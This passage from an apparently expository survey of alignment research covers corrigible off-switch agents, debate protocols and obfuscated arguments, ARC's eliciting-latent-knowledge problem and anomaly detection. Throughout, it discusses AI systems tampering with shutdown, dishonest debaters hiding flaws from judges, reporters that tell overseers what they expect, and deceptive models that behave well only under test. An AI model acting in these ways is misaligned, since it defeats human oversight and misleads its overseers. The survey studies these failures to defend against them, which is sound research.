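Nayebi, who recommends agreeing on a few values because agreement on many may cost too much communication, changes a different premise. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single utility function with five separate ones, in strict order of priority:

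1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact on the world beyond the task;
5. doing the task, for a limited reward.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose the task reward is at most 1 and the smallest possible interference with the off switch counts as 0.01. With a weight of 200, that interference subtracts 2 from the agent's score, more than the task can add. This would not work if the task reward had no limit, because a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for interfering with the switch.

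An agent like this can have complete preferences. Thornley's first theorem does not rule it out, because the agent values preserving access to the switch and so is not indifferent to tampering. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for incomplete preferences and a similar priority, in which no amount of a lesser good outweighs a greater one.

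Nayebi's first theorem shows that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game. In this game, the agent can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off, and each side may know things the other does not. Another theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, which covers the failure with the cranes. Even if such an agent has learned each of the five values with a small mean-squared error and plans slightly worse than optimally, the probability that it violates any of the safety properties stays below a calculable limit, and people still benefit overall.

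These theorems assume that the agent pursues the five values, apart from small errors. Thornley's doubt about training a dislike of tampering applies to this assumption. A mean-squared error is an average, so it can be small even if the agent is badly wrong in rare situations. An error of 10 in one situation out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to it. A limit on the probability of failure also doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe in every situation.

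Soares and colleagues pointed out another danger of a strict order of priorities in 2015. An agent that must put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else may use enormous resources repeatedly checking that people can still switch it off. Nayebi's guarantee of an overall benefit seems to rule out the most extreme version of this behaviour, as long as its assumptions hold.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody tampers with the agent. Nayebi proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that if attackers can change the agent's program, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. He then limits the question to a fixed number of future steps, over which a randomized program can certify safety in polynomial time. An auditor can check the certificate without seeing the agent's private details. An operator could renew the certificate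 regularly, but no certificate would cover what an altered agent might do after its period ends.

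## Judging arguments the judge could not check alone

Nayebi's auditor can approve an agent by checking a certificate, without repeating the calculation behind it. Developers would like a similar way to check other work that AI systems produce. RLHF needs raters who can tell which of two answers is better, and no rater can do this for a 100,000-line program or a contract that takes a week to read. If raters reward whatever looks right to them, training also favours wrong answers that look right.

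Computer scientists have found that a judge who can ask questions needs to read much less to reach a correct verdict. This helps when the judge doesn't have time to read everything.

### Questions to an untrusted prover

In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the interactive proof. A judge with limited time can flip coins and question a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the judge of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one.

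Suppose the question is how many of the four combinations of true and false for *x* and *y* make "*x* or *y*" true. The answer is 3, but the prover claims 4. The judge first uses arithmetization, the technique that gets around the relativization barrier, to turn "*x* or *y*" into *x* + *y* − *xy*. The conversation then goes as follows:

1. The judge asks for the total over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of *x*, so the total is 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2*x* + 1.
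2. The judge picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 57, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value at *x* = 57. The false formula gives 115 and the true one gives 58. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false formula can be right for at most one of the 1,000 numbers.
3. The prover now has to send a formula in *y* that supports 115, which must again be false. The judge picks a random number for *y*, works out *x* + *y* − *xy* and compares.

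The probability that the judge misses the lie is at most 2 in 1,000. With 20 variables there would be 1,048,576 combinations, but the judge would need only 20 rounds of questions.

Adi Shamir extended this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with little time can therefore verify the result of an exponentially long calculation if a prover can carry it out, though the judge must accept a tiny chance of error.

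This does not transfer directly to human judgement. The judge could set *x* to 57 because the formula was in plain view. A person can decide whether a contract clause is fair, but we have no formula for that decision into which we could substitute 57. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box here. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some single-prover methods to such calculations. The other approach is to have two provers compete.

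### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems on a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the system can simply answer questions, without holding a debate each time.

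Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to settle this remaining disagreement, without comparing beaches, prices and weather. Debate depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

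One of their mathematical examples shows how much a debate can reduce what the judge has to read. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The right answer is 82,025. One debater, the proposer, claims 82,026, and the other, the critic, challenges the claim.

The proposer must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 82,026. It might claim 43,390 for the lower half, which is correct, and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. The critic points to the upper half. The proposer divides that half in two and gives a count for each part, the critic points to the part with the wrong count, and so on. After 20 steps the range contains a single number, perhaps 1,000,001, which the proposer must now call prime. The critic gives its factors, 101 × 9,901, and wins.

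The complete argument is a tree of claims with 1,048,576 leaves, one for each number, but the judge has followed only 20 steps and checked one number. If the claimed total is wrong, the claimed sum of at least one half must be wrong too, so the critic can always pick a false claim to challenge. If the proposer has told the truth throughout, every path ends in a true claim and the critic loses.

Irving and colleagues proved that, for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. This matches IP = PSPACE, but the judge needs no arithmetic tricks and only has to decide the last small claim.

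### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The critic in the prime-counting debate has to identify which half is wrong at each step. If only one leaf were wrong, a critic that guessed every time would reach it in about one in a million debates.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can exploit this. They tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used a word ambiguously and later picked the convenient meaning, the opponent could question a copy of that debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong.

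Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides its possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The critic knows the number is not prime, because a fast test can show this without finding the factors. But to identify the range that contains a factor, the critic would have to factor the number, which would take far too long by any published method. If the critic guesses a range at each step, about 1,024 halvings lead to a single possible factor, and the proposer will almost certainly be right that it does not divide RSA-2048.

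The judge can't award the win to a critic that only says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest critic can say that about any long, correct argument. Whether the critic is right or lying, almost every step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to be suspicious of arguments that rely on factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions, because for every one they had been studying, they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. To do this, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

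The 2018 theorem did not rule this out, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would factor RSA-2048 and point to the right range every time. Nobody expected that of real debaters. The hope was that an AI system's own concepts would lead it to the flaw in an argument far too large to search. But an expert often knows an answer for reasons very unlike an explanation a layperson could check step by step, so those reasons may not help to locate the faulty step.

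Barnes and Christiano found a strategy that defeats the forms of debate they knew, but they did not prove that every form must fail. The strategy is much like the hard cases Christiano looks for in his other research. They concluded that people can still trust an argument if it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. Later researchers built a protocol for each kind of argument.

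### Writing out the whole argument

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, the proposer must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest critic can go through the argument line by line, so the proposer cannot hide a flaw in an unwritten step. To argue in this way that RSA-2048 is prime, the proposer would have to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. An honest debater could instead write out the fast test and the proof that it works.

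The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work. Raters could therefore give feedback on a whole contract by reading a fixed number of sentences.

Human judges are not perfectly consistent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version that uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system, the proposer, reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at that study. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

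This version needs an added assumption, because many tiny errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The assumption is that if every predicted probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for an argument of 10,000 steps the method saves work only if *K* is well below 100. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements per dispute, although a version checked in Lean uses different constants.

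This result makes a much more realistic assumption about what debaters can compute than the 2018 theorem does, but it covers fewer cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's calculation may be short even when a version people could check is far too long to write out. A programmer's assistant would have to document why every line of its code works. That requirement may be acceptable for a contract, where people already expect reasons for each clause. The approach does not help with anything the system knows only from experience and can't justify step by step.

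### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to following a single path through a large tree, but they no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a prover, which defends an answer, and the critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs like this:

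1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure, the prover gains when it named the direction of the error correctly and loses when it did not.
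5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge a claim directly.

Suppose exactly one of the prover's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. A critic in the older debate would have to choose one and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false, which implies that the conclusion is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover gains little by exposing the error. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is at most one point.

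An estimator could cast doubt on everything, so the protocol also protects an honest prover by making later rounds count for more. A dishonest estimator must either keep lying until a person judges the last claim or switch to the truth earlier, and switching makes its estimates inconsistent. But it might spread the switch over so many subclaims that no single estimate is far wrong.

The added assumption, stability, prevents this. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose 8 of 12 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority did. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim is certainly false, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most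 a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

A proof whose 100 steps must all hold is much more delicate. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, then each step is 99% likely to be right even though the proof is certain to fail. Here ρ is 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and that has a stable argument with *d* levels, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that limits the prover's average earnings to

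(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256, while one that is right half the time earns at most about 1/512. Training therefore favours correct answers.

The limit on a dishonest prover holds even if its argument is unstable. Stability matters only for usefulness, because without it the protocol may also reject true arguments. In the tree of prime counts, each claim depends on both halves being right, so ρ is 2. With 20 levels, the guaranteed earnings are 1/2²¹, or about one in two million, so the protocol does little better there than checking leaves at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is not known whether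 another protocol could do without stability.

| | Debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power assumed | Unlimited for both debaters | Slightly more than the task needs for the honest debater | Enough for the prover to answer every subclaim, and more for the estimator |
| Arguments it can confirm | Any tree with few enough levels | Those that fit on paper in steps people can check | Those that stay right when a few subclaims are in doubt |
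| What people judge | The last claim on one path | One disputed step | The last claim on one path |
| Remaining gap | A lie can win if nobody can find the flaw | True answers without a complete written argument | True but delicate arguments, and mistakes on some questions |

An earlier version of the newest result's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects this. The estimator's extra work may also be large, since the upper limit on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. For the 12 studies, that factor is about 69 billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator another way.

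The guarantee also holds only on average over the kind of questions used in training. A system that answers 99.9% of them correctly might give its wrong answers where they do the most harm. A company that wants a good training signal can accept that risk more easily than one that must approve a single dangerous decision.

### Experiments with human and model judges

In the 2018 paper's experiment, two programs could see a picture of a handwritten digit, and a third, the judge, could not. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had reliable evidence. Brown-Cohen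 and colleagues report some positive signs on standard datasets from experiments in 2023 and 2024, which mostly used language models as both debaters and judges.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked more at the difference in ability between the judge and the systems it oversees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but success fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. The 2026 paper itself examines whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser or seeing the answer alone, and its title reports that debate helps.

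*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that judges who already knew the answer would not make debate look effective. These are its main results:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, on related topics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
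| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. The paper describes the benefit for people as carrying over to related topics, but a *p*-value of 1.0 is no evidence of that. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance. The improvement on the original questions is better supported, although people were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

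*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is more critical of debate. It has a language model write each speech from two plans, one that fixes the facts and the conclusion and one that sets the style. A debater could then change the style without changing the evidence.

These experiments only partly test the assumptions of the theorems. Every version of debate assumes that people judge the last small claim correctly, or at least that their errors are not systematic. The results for human judges are a reason for caution, but they measure verdicts on whole questions. People may do better on one narrow step. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the arguments were stable, or whether a debater trained hard enough to win would learn to obfuscate. The most direct evidence on obfuscation still comes from human debates in 2020, in which dishonest debaters came up with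 the tactic without being trained to use it.

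## Getting a model to report what it knows

Debate can only use what a debater can put into words for a judge. But a model that predicts the world well may pick up information that never appears in its output and that nobody knows enough to argue about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks how to train such a model to report this information honestly. ARC has since changed the problem several times, and nobody has solved the original version or proved it impossible.

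### The diamond and the camera

Suppose a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond, and an AI system operates the machinery. A predictor within the system takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the highest rating.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it, the model must have worked out in some form that there would be a screen. In this sense the model "knows" that the diamond has gone. More cameras would make tampering harder, but people would then have to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from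 their own AI system.

Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Their problem has these parts:

- The solver has the predictor, its training data and people who can answer questions about situations they understand.
- The solver may assume almost nothing about how the predictor represents the world.
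- The method must work whatever the predictor has learned.
- The reporter must never give an answer that the model clearly knows to be worse than another, and the whole system must cost about as much as it would without a reporter.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of "knows", so it covers only plain facts, such as where the diamond is, and failures in which nobody would dispute that the model had the information.

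The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculation and puts it into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

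| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens all night | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No |
| Later: a thief installs a perfect screen | No | Yes |

If people label 10,000 training questions correctly, both reporters get them all right. If people mislabel ten, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,990. More questions of the same kind would not make training favor the direct translator, just as watching Maria make more choices could not separate her wants from her mistakes.

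### Three rounds of proposals and failures

ARC treats this research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tells a story in which the method produces a bad reporter. The breaker may decide how the predictor works inside, as long as the story is consistent and could happen. If the builder finds a contradiction in the story, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

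The breaker usually imagines that both the predictor and people reason with a network of linked variables, such as the position of the diamond or the voltage in a wire. Real models are messier, but a method that works in the worst case must also work for models this simple.

One proposal trains the reporter on answers from someone who knows more than the viewers. This person operates the machinery, tries to fool the viewers and then answers the questions. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so a reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all 100. This reporter passes training because the operator can only use weaknesses that people can think of, but it fails later, when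 the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder could then give people AI assistants that discover such facts and explain them. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate or a similar method makes these assistants honest. Networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce their errors. The breaker replies that this may take less compute to acquire knowledge than anything people would call science. For example, training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute than training one that only predicts the shape. Because the reporter has to be competitive, the assistants may run out of compute before they have explained everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person they could produce would pass the training without reporting the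 rest of what the predictor knows.

The builder can also train the reporter with a penalty on long calculations, because the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, whereas the direct translator only looks up what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker responds by making the predictor enormous. Suppose it has ten trillion variables, and simulating a person takes a billion steps. Even if the translator has to check only one variable in a thousand to locate the diamond, it needs ten billion steps, so the penalty favours the simulator.

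A variant penalises reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator needs the finished video. The breaker imagines a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the camera is compromised, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, although the thief may still take it. A reporter can therefore finish before an honest one if it stops as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

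Christiano and colleagues found a failure story for every method, but they considered some of the stories weak. For instance, they could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make translation take less computation than simulation. Checking whether a reporter's answers on different inputs are consistent might have the same effect. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He and his colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 ARC would make significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC also invited outsiders to submit methods in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), where it confirmed that every method it had thought of so far failed in some imaginable case.

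### Why a general failure story would count as success

When all his methods fail and he has no new ideas, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into a single account of why alignment could be impossible. In *My research methodology*, he calls this "a second kind of 'victory condition'".

Suppose someone showed that, once a predictor is large enough, simulating a person always takes less computation than translating. Researchers could then stop designing penalties for long calculations and instead measure whether real predictors are that large, or look for some feature of them that keeps the computation needed for translation low. The consensus theorem was useful in this way because it led researchers to study the timing assumptions under which computers can agree.

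ARC has no such account. In each of the stories above, the reporter tracks what people believe, but the failure depends on a different condition: a fact nobody knows, a limited budget or an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought nobody had yet found a failure story that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty, if one exists.

### Arguments weaker than proofs

The predicted video can show a diamond because a diamond is there or because a screen is displaying one. ARC next looked for an exact definition of such reasons. Mathematical proof is too demanding for this purpose, because it has to exclude every possible coincidence, and people can prove very little about large networks.

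*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies a weaker kind of argument, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number up to a million has roughly a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If *x* and *x* + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 13.8² ≈ 191 cases, which gives about 5,200 pairs below a million. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate to about 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and the estimate is low mostly because smaller numbers are prime more often than 1 in 13.8.

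The same reasoning predicts 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by one. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A good method must therefore completely revise its estimate when given this fact.

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments weaker than proofs, and always return a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and left open whether one exists that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an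 estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could predict that its estimate of 5,200 was 1,700 too low, it should have answered 6,900.

### Detecting unusual causes

Later in November 2022, Christiano outlined how such arguments could protect the diamond, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*:

1. Find the usual reason why predicted videos show the diamond in cases without tampering.
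2. When a new video shows the diamond, check whether the same reason still explains it.

The diamond and the screen may produce identical videos, but the predictor should calculate those videos through different steps. The translator had to find which part of the calculation means "diamond", but detecting a difference in the steps doesn't require that.

Success now means warning the owner that the usual explanation does not apply, rather than giving them an answer. Harmless events could also trigger the warning, such as someone moving the diamond to a new pedestal. One commenter on the post thought that in the typical important case, people would want the system to do things for unusual reasons.

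Other researchers have tried practical versions of the idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) evaluates detectors on "quirky" datasets, deliberately modified to give models odd behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theoretical version has made less progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

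### Whether every striking regularity has an explanation

Anomaly detection works only if the model's normal behaviour has an explanation. ARC's No-Coincidence Principle is the conjecture that if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it.

A reversible three-bit circuit turns each string of three bits into a string of three bits, and never turns two strings into the same one. There are eight such strings and 40,320 ways to rearrange them, so a randomly chosen rearrangement has a one in 40,320 chance of leaving every string unchanged. For strings of ten bits, the number of rearrangements has 2,640 digits. The principle implies that if a ten-bit circuit leaves every string unchanged, there is a reason, such as its second half undoing its first. ARC has not proved the principle. If it is false,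 a network could reliably do something dangerous without any explanation for a detector to use.

Even if an explanation exists, it may not be recoverable from the finished network. If someone applied indistinguishability obfuscation to a network, no efficient analysis of its weights could find the structure that training had put there. ARC therefore wants to observe training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The solver can then use the network's whole training history, not just its final weights. An AI company can record this history for its own models, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished network cannot.

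### Estimating how often a model would fail badly

*Competing with sampling* explains a more measurable goal that the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025. Developers would build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They would estimate how often the model produces catastrophic outputs and train it to lower that estimate, while a second process searches for kinds of input that raise the estimate.

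Random testing is too slow if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. If they know the events are independent, they can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

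Real networks will have much more complicated structure. ARC expects that an explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would read it and produce the estimate.

How good should the estimates be? ARC's answer is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that they can always be at least as good as those from random tests. For every type of network there should be an estimation program, and for every choice of weights an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights. Given the explanation and an error tolerance ε, the program should estimate the network's average output and meet three conditions:

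- it takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs;
- its average squared error is no larger than the error expected from that many random tests;
- it is "mechanistic".

The explanation could be nothing more than the average itself. To prevent this, ARC fixes part of the input at random and asks for the average over the rest, so the program must be able to produce many different averages for the network.

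ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic program must derive its estimate from the network's structure, without relying on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a rough argument puts the average output of a network with 20-bit inputs at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random testing gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic program gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it adjusts only for the tested inputs until an explanation covers the other 1,048,476. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but the caution makes more sense for a deceptive model, which could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

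An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so in another version of the principle, a second program monitors the training and writes the explanation in about the time that training takes. Producing a model this way would cost developers roughly twice as much as training alone.

ARC changed its goal because it had no way to tell when an estimate was good enough. Under the new goal, an experiment or a proof can show whether a method does at least as well as random tests.

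### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this goal for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit receives a weighted sum of all the outputs from the previous layer. The weights here are random, as they are before training, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

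The method uses the distribution of values in each layer to calculate the distribution in the next, without running the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method tracks the averages, then how pairs of units vary together, then higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from normal. Each additional order makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

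For networks with *n* units per layer and a fixed number of layers, random testing takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only time proportional to *n*/ε², which is *n* times faster. The proof covers units that compute polynomials and applies when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². In experiments they used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer:

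| Hidden layers | Advantage over random testing for the same amount of arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | None once the method tracks fourth-order statistics |

These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes more wall-clock time than random testing, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

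The results for rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random tests. With that many tests, guessing zero is better than sampling when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

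The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists several other random problems on which the center has matched random testing, such as estimating the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't yet know where a diamond is. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after every training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. In trained networks, the higher-order statistics that the method leaves out can become important. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. It is also not known whether any mechanistic method can match random testing on very deep or narrow networks, even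 with random weights.

### What remains of the original goal

ARC did not make these changes to escape an impossibility result, since there was none. It was looking for a problem exact enough to work on. Each version keeps a different part of what the owner of the diamond wanted:

| Version | What the owner would still get | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | A true answer to a plain question | No method that works in the worst case |
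| Heuristic arguments | An exact account of why the model predicts something | Nothing that connects the account to the diamond |
| Anomaly detection | A warning when the usual explanation fails | What happened, and whether it matters |
| No-Coincidence Principle | Grounds to expect that an explanation exists | A way to find it |
| Catastrophe estimation | The probability of failures too rare to appear in tests | A detector that recognises every catastrophe |

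The last gap brings back the original problem, because a detector that judges videos as people do will label the perfect screen harmless. Even an exact estimate would then measure only how often people would notice a theft. *Competing with sampling* recognises that a model could fool a detector less clever than itself, and treats this as a separate problem. Anomaly detection might help solve it, but ARC has mostly set that work aside.

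If the newest version worked for trained networks, it could be enough for a developer who fears a rare failure that anyone would recognise, such as a model deleting a hospital's records. It would not be enough for the diamond's owner, because it does not reveal whether the diamond is still there.

### What the record implies about clean problems

Christiano expected that people who work on a clean problem for long enough will usually find either a solution or a clear reason why there is none. About five years after *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC has neither for the original problem. This is only weak evidence against his view, because he allowed ten or even a hundred years for many problems, and few people have worked on this one.

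It is also weak evidence that the problem is impossible, because researchers have looked for a convincing general failure story too, without finding one.

One could also object that the problem was never clean, because nobody has defined what it means for a model to "know" something. This objection defends Christiano's claim about clean problems but makes the claim less relevant to alignment. ARC's later goal has the same weakness because it depends on the word "mechanistic", which is also undefined.

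As Christiano's view predicts, ARC made quick progress when it had an exact question. It took up random networks in 2025 and published full proofs for wide ones in May 2026. However, ARC chose to start with the simplest networks. Explaining the structure that training adds would be a harder test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

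## Arguments that no advanced AI can be aligned

Nobody has proved ARC's original problem impossible, but some writers make the broader claim that no advanced AI can be aligned by any method. A single aligned advanced AI would refute this claim.

### Yampolskiy's demand for a proof of solvability

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) observes that AI safety researchers assume people can control highly capable systems, although nobody has rigorously shown that they can. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they commit resources to solving it.

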